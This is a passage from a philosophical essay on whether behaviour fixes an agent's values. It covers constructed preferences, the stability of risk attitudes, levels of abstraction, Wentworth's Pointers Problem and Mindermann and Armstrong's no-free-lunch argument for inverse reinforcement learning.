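One of Stigler and Becker's examples is music. People who listen to a lot of it often come to want more. Stigler and Becker say that such a listener wanted to enjoy music all along and has become better at it with practice, though it would be natural to say that her taste has changed. Her utility is U(M, Z), where M is her appreciation of music and Z is everything else she enjoys. M depends on the time t she spends listening and the skill S she has built up. As S grows, an hour of listening yields more M, so she may listen more although U has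 not changed.

They explain habits in a similar way. Thinking through each decision takes effort, so it can be sensible to rely on a rule that has worked before. Lichtenstein and Slovic allow an explanation like this for their own results, since starting from the prize saves effort and may do little harm outside an experiment designed to exploit it.

Anchoring is harder to reconcile with fixed tastes, because a social security number doesn't change anyone's income or skill. The best reply is that people think the number is informative. According to Yoon and colleagues, 34 percent of participants in one earlier experiment and 15 percent in another said they thought so.

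Ariely and colleagues tested this reply with 44 students who priced three different noises. Before pricing each noise, the students considered one payment. Half considered 10 cents, then 50, then 90, and the others considered the same payments in reverse order. If the figures were information, both groups would have had the same information by the third noise, and their prices should have matched. But the group that started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, and the group that started at 10 asked for 45. The first figure mattered more than the most recent one, although it had come with a different noise.

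A defender of fixed tastes could explain this by adding another cost or another kind of skill. Stigler and Becker accepted that their proposal could not be proved directly and wanted economists to judge it by how much it explained. It accounts well for music and habits but poorly for this case.

### Stability in risk-taking and in basic values

Experiments on constructed preferences usually examine a few answers given within about an hour, so they tell us little about whether a person's preferences stay the same from one month to the next. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, measured willingness to take risks in 39 ways. Their participants were 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, and 109 of them took all the tests again six months later.

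There were three kinds of measure. In self-reports, people said how willing they were to take risks, either in general or in situations such as white-water rafting. In frequency measures, they reported how often they smoked, gambled or did other risky things. In behavioural tasks, they chose between lotteries or played games, mostly for money.

| Kind of measure | Number of measures | Average correlation within the kind | Average correlation after six months |
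|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | 22 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Frequency measures | 8 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Behavioural tasks | 9 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

The behavioural tasks hardly agreed with one another. When Frey and colleagues ranked the participants from boldest to most cautious on each task, the combined ranking was close to what random rankings would produce. The average correlation between tasks and self-reports was only 0.06.

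Unreliable measures cannot correlate strongly even when they measure the same thing. To correct for this, statisticians divide a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With the averages in the table, this gives 0.06 / √(0.68 × 0.46), or about 0.11. Frey and colleagues made the correction separately for each pair of measures, and the gap between tasks and self-reports remained.

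They also found a general factor, a single score that captures what many measures have in common, as general intelligence does for mental tests. Scores on it six months apart correlated at 0.85. Mata, Frey and colleagues compare it with the general factor in mental illness, which captures about half of the variation in symptoms. The comparison needs some care because Frey's model explained only 31 percent of all the variation. The general factor accounted for 61 percent of that, or about a fifth of the total. It accounted for almost none of the variation in the behavioural tasks.

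A score based on many measures tends to be more stable than any one of them because their errors partly cancel out. This cannot fully explain the difference in stability, since combining the lottery tasks into a separate factor did little to improve their stability. Frey and colleagues suggest that a person's results differ across tasks partly because people construct preferences in response to each task's instructions and format.

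Basic values seem to be stable over longer periods. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten of them, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and measures them by asking people how much each matters to them. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed several thousand adults in New Zealand for three years, and Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) followed young Italians for eight. In both studies, people who cared more than others about a value mostly still did later, although the average importance of some values changed. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) found that a change in one value tends to come with changes in others. Someone who comes to care more about achievement, for example, is likely to care a little less about values that conflict with it.

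### What stays the same

These results are compatible with the evidence that people construct preferences when they choose. A correlation over time measures whether people keep the same rank relative to one another. A woman may remain more cautious than her neighbours for years, even though the price she asks for a bet depends on how someone puts the question.

Some comparisons that people make between options are stable too. The best example here is a version of the noise experiment with 90 students, higher payments and social security numbers as anchors. Students with higher numbers asked for more money, an average of $5.76 against $3.55, but their numbers had no detectable effect on where they afterwards ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. Nearly all the business students valued a keyboard above a trackball, but this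 is weaker evidence, since anyone who knew that keyboards usually cost more would do the same.

People's trade-offs are less stable. In a further experiment, 59 people chose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the noise. To avoid the drink, those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds of it, and those who had first considered three minutes would put up with an average of 162 seconds. Preference reversals also involve a trade-off between the chance of winning and the size of the prize. So people may know that they dislike both the drink and the noise without having a settled view of how much noise is as bad as a given amount of the drink. A utility function has to include such rates of exchange, whereas a description of someone as cautious does not.

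People can construct the same answer repeatedly if they have the same material to work with. A tendency that lasts for years therefore need not come from a lasting preference, though mentalists might say it must. Frey and colleagues suggest that self-reports of risk-taking are consistent because people recall similar episodes from their lives each time. If a friend asks a woman every year whether she likes taking risks, she may work out her answer afresh each time and still say no, because she always thinks of the motorcycle she decided not to buy.

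## Which level of description fixes an agent's values

A woman can be consistently cautious even though the prices she asks for bets vary, so what an agent wants seems to depend partly on how much detail we include when we describe the agent. This might appear to let us attribute any values we like to anyone by choosing the right description.

### Levels of abstraction

A definition from the philosophy of information helps show why we don't have that freedom. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, define a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable together with a specification of the values it can take and the feature of the world it stands for. If one researcher records people's heights in feet and another records them in metres, they may use the same variable, but their observables differ, and they would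 be wrong to compare their numbers directly.

A driver in Rome can describe a traffic light with one observable that has the values red, amber and green. A driver in Oxford needs a fourth value, because red and amber light up together for part of the cycle. An engineer who wants to build the light needs wavelengths. None of these levels of description includes the height of the post, so we cannot use any of them to ask how tall the light is.

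A level of description doesn't tell us how the world behaves until we add a rule about which combinations of observations occur. Each of the four lights at a junction can be green, for example, but they are never all green at once. We can treat a claim about an agent's values as a rule of this kind. Take a car dealer who never tells a buyer anything false but keeps quiet about faults. The claim that he is honest with buyers is true if we observe only whether his statements are true, but false if we also record what he leaves out. Once we have chosen one of these levels, his conduct determines whether the claim is true.

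Floridi and Sanders think that even whether something is an agent depends on the level of description. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change without an outside stimulus, and can alter the rules by which it changes. A customer using a program that learns will see it do all three, but someone who reads the code will see it following fixed rules and will deny that it alters them.

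Floridi and Sanders call their position "pluralism without relativism". They advise against asking absolute questions, "for they just create an absolute mess", but we can still compare levels by how well they fit together, how fully they use the data, and whether they allow the explanations and predictions we want. Someone tasting a wine needs to know its acidity and colour, while someone ordering a case needs to know the price and the supplier. Someone about to buy a used car should describe the dealer at the level that includes what he leaves unsaid.

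With their account, we can also say what is wrong with some attributions. In the simplest series of levels, every reading at a finer level belongs to exactly one reading at the coarser level above it. For example, each wavelength that a working traffic light emits counts as red, amber or green, so the driver's description of the colour cannot conflict with the engineer's description of the wavelength.

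Two descriptions of Alexander's blue-minimizing robot, "it fires at high blue readings" and "it fires at blue objects", agree only in ordinary rooms, where a high blue reading always comes from a blue object. In other settings, the same reading could come from a blue chair, a hologram or a yellow chair seen through a colour-inverting lens. We then can't infer an object's colour from the reading, so we can't translate one description into the other. We can show that this translation fails without deciding what the robot wants.

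Some apparent contradictions also disappear when we state the level. In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2008), Floridi uses the example of Kant's antinomies, pairs of arguments that seem to prove opposite conclusions. But a set of observables does not include the reason for choosing it. In *On Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2014), Jan van Leeuwen asks how we should specify levels and suggests annotating each one with the perspective behind it. That perspective matters for values because people attribute them for different purposes. A buyer predicting what the dealer will do and a judge deciding whether he broke the law may need different levels, in which case both can be right. But two buyers with the same purpose can still disagree about which level serves it, and one of them can be mistaken.

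### Too little detail and too much

A woman travels from Berlin to Hamburg for a meeting on Thursday, then to Munich for a wedding on Saturday, then back to Berlin to be home on Sunday night. If each journey shows that she prefers the city she goes to, then she prefers Hamburg to Berlin, Munich to Hamburg, and Berlin to Munich. Like the stamp collector, she has paid three times to end up where she started. Her preferences look cyclic only because this description leaves out the dates and her reasons for travelling.

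A description like this underfits, meaning it is too simple to capture the pattern in what she does. The theory that people care only about money also underfits, and it makes anyone who tips a waiter in a town they'll never revisit look irrational. At the coarsest level, everyone has the same values, because everyone prefers good things to bad ones, but people who disagree about what is good can still want opposite things.

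We can also describe preferences in too much detail. Suppose a man sitting on a park bench raises his left arm by two centimetres at a quarter past three on 7 May. We could attribute to him a preference for raising his left arm by two centimetres on that bench at that time. This fits what he did perfectly, and nobody can refute it, because that occasion won't recur. But we can't use it to predict what he'll do the next time he sits down. If we described people only by such preferences, even those who make the Allais choices would count as perfectly rational.

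Behaviour tends to look more rational the more finely we describe it. In scope neglect, for example, people asked what they would pay to save birds from an oil spill often offer about as much for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. If they value saving as many birds as possible, this is a bias, because a hundred times the benefit hardly changes their offer. If they want to feel the satisfaction of having helped as cheaply as possible, they have made no mistake. The second value fits their offers better, but psychologists still call scope neglect a bias, and anyone who wants to change her answer after seeing both figures presumably cares about the birds.

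This suggests that we could choose a level by starting with errors that people acknowledge and rejecting any description so detailed that it turns those errors into preferences. On this view, a person's values are like the written standard for how a browser should request a web page, and her brain is like the browser. The standard may be vague or even inconsistent in places, while the browser always does something definite. When the browser departs from the standard, programmers say that the browser has a bug rather than rewriting the standard to fit.

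However, programmers can look up the standard, and nobody has written one for a person. A list of acknowledged errors already contains judgements about what people value, so it isn't independent evidence about their values. The list also rules out only descriptions that are too fine. It doesn't rule out the theory that people care only about money, which would still count many acknowledged errors as errors but would also count most acts of kindness as errors.

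### Which differences between options count

The trick with the man's arm works for any series of choices. Suppose someone chooses from a menu on each of fifty occasions, and we include the occasion in the description of each option, so that an apple on the first occasion becomes "an apple on occasion 1". No option then appears on more than one menu. A utility function that assigns 1 to each option she chose and 0 to each one she turned down will therefore fit all fifty choices. The same method would work if she had chosen by rolling a die. The simulated people in the Dutch experiment chose at random and all violated the axiom, but none of them would violate it if their options were described this way.

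But a finer description is sometimes the right one. Amartya Sen imagines a guest who takes nothing when a single apple is left in the bowl, but would have taken one if there had been two. No utility function defined only over "taking an apple" and "taking nothing" fits both choices. Yet the guest's behaviour isn't odd, because he likes apples but doesn't like to take the last one. Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something about what the person is trying to do.

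In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposes that we treat two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple leaves none for anyone else, which is a reason to prefer taking one of two apples. We may therefore distinguish "the last apple" from "an apple when there is another", which makes the guest's choices consistent. The date on which a man raises his arm gives him no reason to prefer one movement to another, so Broome's rule doesn't let us distinguish the movements by date.

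One of Broome's examples is harder. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have been climbing. Maurice might deny that his preferences are cyclic by distinguishing two ways of staying at home, one in which he has turned down Rome and one in which he has turned down the mountains. On Broome's rule, he may do this only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. His preferences are therefore cyclic unless refusing to climb really is cowardly and that is a reason against it.

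We can't settle the question by watching Maurice, because nobody can offer him a choice between staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains. We also need a view about what counts as a good reason, which strict revealed preference theorists hoped to do without.

Broome's rule also seems less useful than Thoma's for predicting what an agent will do. A man who refuses to sign contracts on the thirteenth of the month has no good reason to care about the date, so Broome's rule treats a contract on the thirteenth and the same contract on the fourteenth as one option, and he is inconsistent. But anyone who does business with him should distinguish them. Thoma's rule does, because it includes any feature that the agent perceives and that would change his choice. Broome's rule seems better for deciding whether his choices make sense.

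### A hundred lunches

For prediction, we can compare levels by the length of the descriptions they allow, much as Dennett does when he asks whether a pattern is real. Suppose a woman eats 100 lunches at work over twenty weeks and has fish at 80 of them. She has fish on 2 of the 20 Fridays and on 78 of the other 80 days, so the rule "fish except on Fridays" is wrong four times, twice on Fridays and twice on other days.

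Listing whether she had fish each day takes one bit per lunch, or 100 bits. We can use fewer bits by giving likely events short codes and unlikely events long ones. The best code uses −log₂ p bits for an event with probability p. If we know only that she eats fish 80 percent of the time, each fish lunch takes 0.32 bits and each other lunch takes 2.32 bits. The total is 80 × 0.32 + 20 × 2.32, or about 72 bits.

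With the Friday rule, we only have to record whether the rule was right each day. It was right 96 percent of the time, so each success takes about 0.06 bits and each failure about 4.64. This comes to about 24 bits. We also have to state the rule itself, which we'll suppose takes 20 bits.

| Description | Bits for the rule | Bits for the lunches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of every lunch | 0 | 100 | 100 |
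| Fish, 80 percent of the time | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Fish except on Fridays | 20 | 24 | 44 |

The middle level of detail, which keeps the day of the week and drops the particular date, gives the shortest description. The table leaves out the bits needed to state the rates of 80 and 96 percent, but these would add only about 7 bits to each of the last two rows. The 20-bit figure is more doubtful, because the length of a rule depends on the language we write it in. Still, the rule would have to be longer than about 48 bits before the cruder description became shorter.

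The result also depends on how long we have been watching. At these rates, the Friday rule shortens the record of her lunches by about half a bit per lunch, so it takes about 42 lunches to offset the bits needed to state the rule. During the first eight weeks, "fish, 80 percent of the time" would be the better description. The best level may therefore become finer as we gather evidence, although the woman hasn't changed.

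Adding still more detail doesn't help. We could treat the four exceptions as preferences tied to particular dates, such as soup on the Tuesday of the ninth week. But picking out 4 days from 100 takes about 22 bits, nearly as many as recording them as errors, and the dates will not recur. We can use the Friday rule to predict next Friday's lunch. Using the crude rate, we would predict fish and probably be wrong, and the list of past lunches gives us no prediction unless we look for a pattern in it.

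But the shortest description may not capture what she wants. If the canteen seldom cooks fish on Fridays, the rule predicts her lunches very well but reflects the cook's choices more than her preferences. We could find this out by adding the day's menu to our observables. Even then, the description that best predicts an agent's behaviour may not separate what the agent wants from the mistakes it makes.

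### Goals of parts of a person

We can also attribute wants at a level below the whole person. We naturally say that part of the man who is allergic to chocolate wants the bar and part of him wants to avoid the hives. *The Selfish Goal* (Huang and Bargh, 2014) turns this way of talking into a psychological theory, on which processes within a person, called goals, guide what she does, sometimes in contradictory directions. On this theory, an active goal can affect how she takes in information and what she is likely to do without her being aware of it. These effects promote the goal's own end and need not serve her overall interests.

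Huang and Bargh use "selfish" as a metaphor, meaning that a goal affects a person as if it were interested only in its own completion. On their view, behaviour results from a selection among goals, but we observe and interpret it at the level of the individual. An observer who assumes that the person has a single set of aims will then find inconsistencies that disappear when she looks at the goals one at a time.

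Some of the research behind theories like this one has not held up well. To show that goals can work unconsciously, psychologists have relied heavily on priming experiments, which test, for instance, whether people do better on a task after seeing words about achievement. Christine Harris and colleagues reported in 2013 that they had twice failed to reproduce a well-known priming result of this kind. The more modest idea that people have competing motives doesn't depend on such experiments, since most of us have noticed competing motives in ourselves.

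Dividing an agent into parts makes it very easy to overfit. If we may add a new part whenever someone does something surprising, we can explain the man's arm movement by a part of him that wanted to move his arm. The lunch example suggests that we should add a part only if it simplifies our explanation more than it complicates it. Bennett's unity condition also helps us decide when to add one. Suppose that the man takes a longer way home past the sweet shop, tells himself that one bar won't hurt, and forgets to mention the chocolate to his doctor. A desire for chocolate unites these actions and competes with the desire that makes him read labels and carry ointment, so we have a reason to attribute both desires. If he just scratches whenever his skin itches, we gain nothing by saying that a part of him wants to scratch.

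An agent's parts sometimes have more complete preferences than the agent as a whole. John Wentworth thinks people's values are probably incomplete, and in the discussion below his essay *The Pointers Problem*, he suggests representing a person with incomplete values as a set of subagents that each have a complete ranking.

Take the woman who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. We can describe her as having one part that cares about ancient monuments and another that cares about wildlife, and say that she prefers one option to another if and only if at least one part ranks it higher and neither ranks it lower. She then prefers losing the panda to losing both, but has no preference between losing the panda and losing the pyramids. She therefore has no utility function, although each part has one. Her preferences still can't be cyclic, unlike those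 of a committee that decides by majority.

### The agent's own categories

In all these examples an observer chooses the level. *The Pointers Problem* mainly argues that the agent's own picture of the world already supplies a level. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of their friends. They don't care directly about molecules, and they had values long before anyone knew what a quantum field was. They also care about more than the light that reaches their eyes. Someone who wants her friends to be happy would not be satisfied if they only looked happy.

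Wentworth considers what this means for an AI that tries to serve people. He imagines one that shows a man pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world as high as a similar one without it. When a mass grave appears in a news photograph, he ranks that world low. He cares about what happens in these worlds, but the AI has described his values in terms of what he sees, so it may conclude that he wants genocides kept out of the news.

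We can't always tell from an agent's choices whether we have described its values at the wrong level. Suppose a woman cares whether her friends are happy, h, but sees only their faces, o. She chooses the action a that gives the highest expected value of u(h), where u is her utility function, given o and a. That expected value depends only on o and a, so we can write it as v(o, a). An agent that cared only about faces and actions, with v as its utility function, would make exactly the same choices. But its values would be different from hers, and a machine that learned v could satisfy it by making her friends smile, even if they weren't happy.

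The difficulty with using the agent's own categories is that some of them may not correspond to anything. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. One commenter imagines a more serious case, someone who believes her ancestors can still be pleased or upset and justifies almost everything she does as a way of making them happy. If she stops believing this, she might give up the values that rested on it, keep them for other reasons, or come to think of her ancestors' happiness in a more abstract way. We can't tell from her old categories which of these would be faithful to what she valued.

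Other categories depend less on a particular picture of the world. Wentworth argues that even an alien who saw the world very differently could notice that trees have a lot in common, and that examining one tells us about the others. If he is right, at least part of the level of description at which people value things consists of patterns that other agents can find too.

### Whether a person has one set of values

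In the comments on *The Pointers Problem*, Charlie Steiner defends his view that people have no True Values by pointing out that someone else can describe a person at many levels, and that the person's values would not appear at some of them. He isn't referring to the several levels at which people themselves think.

Steiner compares the search for True Values to asking which fraction is the true approximation of π. 3 is easy to remember, 22/7 is more precise, and 355/113 is much more precise but harder to remember. We choose one according to how much precision we need, and none of them is the true one. He thinks describing a person's values is similar but involves a vast number of such trade-offs. In *Goodhart* he concedes that assuming there is a single fact about what we want is so convenient that we can hardly avoid it.

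One might object that these fractions all approximate π, which is definite, so the comparison seems to assume what Steiner denies. But he can answer that the definite thing is the person, with her brain and her behaviour. No list of values would be identical to her, just as no fraction equals π, although some lists describe her better than others. The comparison then shows that several descriptions can be acceptable, but not that there is no further fact about what she values.

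In his reply, Wentworth agrees that a human being, considered as a physical system, can appear to want different things at different levels, and that it makes no sense to talk about human values at the level of atoms. But he denies that this prevents the phrase "human values" from referring to one definite thing. Suppose he builds a robot and writes a utility function into it. An observer who studies its circuits might attribute one goal to it, and an observer who studies its machine code might attribute another. Some of its components may have small control loops that look like further goals. Yet when Wentworth talks about the utility function he wrote, it is clear what he means, because his concept includes the level at which that function exists. He admits that it may be hard to specify exactly which physical thing the concept refers to, and this is the problem his essay is about.

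He also thinks Steiner's view leads to a bad result. If a person has many sets of values and the AI must satisfy one of them, the AI could, it seems, simply pick one. Steiner agrees that this looks wrong, but thinks we will have to find some way to deal with it, since there is no unique set of values to use instead.

Wentworth seems right that having many levels of description doesn't by itself make "human values" ambiguous. A street map and a geological map describe the same city differently, but people who ask for directions to the station still mean something definite. His robot is a favourable case, though, because an engineer wrote its utility function and can identify it as the one he put there, even if someone else would describe the machine differently. Nobody wrote a utility function into us, so what we mean by a person's values has to come from how we use the word, and we may not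 all use it in the same way. When the allergic man's wife says that he doesn't really want chocolate, she may be thinking of what he tells her in the morning, while the shopkeeper who says that he does may be thinking of what he buys on the way home.

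## Whether behaviour can separate what an agent wants from how it errs

The allergic man's wife and the shopkeeper could agree about everything he does and still disagree about which of his purchases are mistakes. To show that buying chocolate is a mistake, the wife has to know what he wants. But if she works out what he wants from what he buys, she first has to know which purchases are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) argue that she can't solve this problem by watching him for longer or by looking for the simplest explanation of his behaviour.

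### Chocolate or salad

They treat behaviour as the result of a planner acting on a reward function. The reward function, R, represents what the agent wants and gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π.

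Suppose a woman's canteen offers chocolate or salad every day, and she always takes the chocolate. Three very different pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for chocolate | Reward for salad | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Chocolate |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| Habit: takes the chocolate whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Neither |

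Suppose a woman chooses chocolate over salad, and a friend later fetches her lunch. If she is rational, the friend should bring chocolate. If she is anti-rational, meaning that she chooses what she wants less, the friend should bring salad. If she chooses chocolate only out of habit and prefers neither, the friend can bring either.

Watching more lunches won't help the friend decide. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. All three pairs predict chocolate with certainty, so no number of lunches will change the odds between them.

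The friend could experiment by, say, raising the price of the chocolate. If the woman then switches to salad, she doesn't have a habit of taking chocolate whatever happens, but she may have a habit of taking chocolate when it is cheap and salad when it isn't. To avoid testing such habits one by one, Mindermann and Armstrong suppose that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, so further observation would add nothing.

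### The no-free-lunch result

Even with this knowledge, the observer cannot rule out any reward function, because for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner that turns R into π. To prove this, choose the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. The name "no free lunch" comes from machine learning, where such theorems show that no method can succeed without some assumption about the problems it will face.

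A machine that tries to help the woman can therefore do badly. Suppose it has to choose her lunch, and she values one dish at 1 and the other at −1, but the machine doesn't know which she prefers. If it always serves the same dish, she may be 2 points a day worse off than if it had served the other. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 point a day on average whichever dish she prefers, and the machine can't guarantee a smaller loss. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally in 2017 that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

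One conference referee thought Mindermann and Armstrong had added little to Everitt's theorem but considered their other result, about simplicity, new and important.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the true pair

Scientists usually get around such theorems by preferring simple explanations. Kolmogorov complexity is a standard way to make this preference precise. It measures an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An observer who uses it halves an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit in that program.

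Each of the three explanations of the woman's lunches can be extended to her whole life. The habit explanation becomes a planner that produces her entire policy, paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The rational planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational version reverses both the planner and the signs of the rewards. Over a lifetime, the rational version implies that she wanted every typing error and every missed train, although "she is rational and wants chocolate" sounded sensible as an explanation of her lunches. Mindermann and Armstrong call these pairs degenerate, and show in three steps that they are about as simple as any pair that fits her behaviour.

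1. Take a program for any pair (p, R) that fits, including the true one. Adding an instruction to apply p to R gives a program for the policy. If K is Kolmogorov complexity, K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a, where a is the length of the instruction.
2. A program for the policy needs only a few more instructions to become a program for a degenerate pair, so K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b.
3. It follows that K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

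The true pair can therefore be simpler than the degenerate ones by at most a small constant. The true pair also has a negated version, (−p, −R), in which the reward is the opposite of what the agent really wants and the planner's mistakes and successes are swapped. This version needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the true pair.

"About as simple" still allows the two programs to differ in length. If the mirror image took ten more bits to write, the true pair would start out 1,024 times as probable. But the length of a program depends on the language, and a language with a short command for minimising and none for maximising might favour the mirror image. The referee made a related complaint about an earlier draft, which put no upper limit on the constant.

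Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help either. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the habit explanation is still almost as simple as the policy. Requiring a simple reward function also favours the habit explanation, which sets the reward to zero, and requiring a simple planner favours one that just picks the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't rule out degenerate pairs, because one can meet this condition by treating half of the woman's life as habit and the other half as getting exactly what she wanted.

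### What the argument assumes

These proofs assume that any function from rewards to policies counts as a planner, that the policy is the only evidence, and that the programming language can briefly express operations such as "take the highest" or "reverse the sign". Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones.

Their main reason is that a believable pair must contain a lot of information about mistakes. It must determine how far each of a person's decisions falls short of the best one, and why anchors seem to influence what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. Judgements about rationality also vary. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people asked about the Allais choices sometimes changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing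 an argument.

This shows that any pair we would accept is complex, but the woman's policy is complex too. If wants and a flawed way of pursuing them really do produce her behaviour, the shortest program for it may contain both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer because they are built from that program, so the conjecture could be false. Even so, a preference for simplicity would favour the true pair over its mirror image by only a few instructions.

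The choice between "she wants chocolate" and "she wants salad" matters even though both predict the same lunches, because it determines what a helper should bring her. The argument may also seem to prove too much, because physicists face a similar choice. They explain events by laws and initial conditions, but a "law" that lists everything that ever happens would fit just as well. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* responds with a theory on which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour relativity over this theory, but anyone who only wants predictions can use either.

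This reply works for prediction, but physicists also want to know what would have happened under different initial conditions. They can often set up those conditions and test whether the same laws hold. To do the same with the woman, we would have to give her a new goal and see what actions her planner produced.

### Restricting the possible planners

The most common reply is to allow only some planners. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour, often assume that people are nearly rational and that their errors are random. This assumption rules out an anti-rational planner. The chance of choosing an option is then proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is its value and σ measures how noisy the choices are. If a commuter takes the train on 90 days and the bus on 10, the odds are 9 to 1, so the train is worth σ ln 9, or about 2.2σ, more to her than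 the bus.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists interpret the same formula differently. Economists assume that the commuter made the best choice every day, and that on the 10 bus days she had reasons nobody else could see, such as a friend on board. The formula fits equally well whether those trips are treated as preferences, as in economics, or as noise, as in the other field.

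For some purposes, it hardly matters whether behaviour can separate what people want from how they err. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. This improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 percent. Most travellers want to reach their destination, and a few odd turns among millions of trips probably do little harm.

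Random errors are a poor description of people who make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the woman in the canteen values a reward r that is d days away at r/(1 + d). Psychologists often find this pattern, called hyperbolic discounting, in people. Chocolate gives her a reward of 6 at once, and salad gives her a reward of 10 two days later, when she feels better for having eaten it. At the counter she compares 6 with 10/3 and takes the chocolate. If she has to order a week ahead, she compares 6/8 with 10/10 and orders the salad. Anyone who discounted by a fixed percentage a day would make the same choice both times, so a model that combines such discounting with random errors has to treat one of her regular orders as noise. A model that includes hyperbolic discounting explains both orders with a single reward function.

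We can even learn more from the bias than from rational behaviour. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) mentions research from 2021 in which human irrationality, when modelled correctly, helped researchers infer rewards. The woman starts ordering salad when she has to order more than two days ahead, because at two days the options appeal to her equally: 6/(1 + 2) = 10/(3 + 2). From the point at which she switches, we can calculate that salad is worth 5/3 as much to her as chocolate. If she always ordered salad, we would know only that it was worth more.

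But the model also implies that her orders at the counter are mistakes, because it compares the two dishes before discounting. One could also say that she wants chocolate when it is in front of her and salad when it isn't, and that she gets what she wants both times. Restricting the planners lets us calculate a reward function only because we have already decided what counts as an error.

Some ambiguity remains even if we have the right planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the known result that an agent will behave the same way if we add a reward for entering a state and subtract it, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. The amount can be anything that depends only on the state. For example, we could reward a walker for taking the path into a park and penalise her for leaving. This makes no difference until someone reroutes the path. A machine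 that has learned to value the path may then keep taking it for no reason. Watching the walker in several parks reduces this ambiguity, but it doesn't reveal whether she is rational.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which departures from the standard models still allow sound conclusions about rewards. They conclude in a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that a very mild error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

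Suppose a man is indifferent between 10 points today and a prize in 100 days. If he discounts the future by 2 percent a day, the prize is worth 10/0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 75 points, to him when he gets it. An observer who assumes he discounts by 1 percent a day will calculate 10/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 27 points. An error of one percentage point in her model of his planner makes her underestimate how much he values the prize by a factor of nearly three.

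An observer who assumes the wrong model of how an agent chooses may not notice the mistake, because the model can still fit the agent's choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the standard noisy model can fit any policy that gives every option some chance of being chosen. The model will therefore always yield a reward function for such a policy, but this need not be the agent's own if the agent doesn't choose the way the model assumes.

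*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. It assumes that a single reward function close to the true one explains what the expert does in every environment. A machine that learns from her should then do about as well as she would in a new environment, apart from the usual estimation errors. The guarantee also covers some mistakes about how consistent she is. If she is half as consistent as the machine assumes, it will infer rewards half as large as the true ones, but in the same order.

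The 2026 result doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's finding. They ask what happens when the behaviour is close to what the model predicts, and similar behaviour can come from very different rewards. The 2026 result starts with a reward that is close to the true one, so it excludes the mirror image. It also guarantees only that the machine will do about as well as the expert. If she is slightly mistaken about her aim, the machine may learn her mistake too.

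### Looking inside the agent

We could also use more than behaviour. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand would almost certainly win by the odds, but Bob has been playing so confidently that he may have the one hand that beats it. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the winner the money. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The reward functions in these two explanations are exact opposites in this hand.

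If Alice is a program, we can settle the question by reading her code. One version calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. Another calculates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. So the way she calculates can reveal a difference that her behaviour doesn't, as a mentalist would expect.

Reading the program helps only if we know what its parts represent, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. The value signals in monkeys' brains don't solve this problem, because researchers usually identify them by assuming that a monkey tends to choose what it values.

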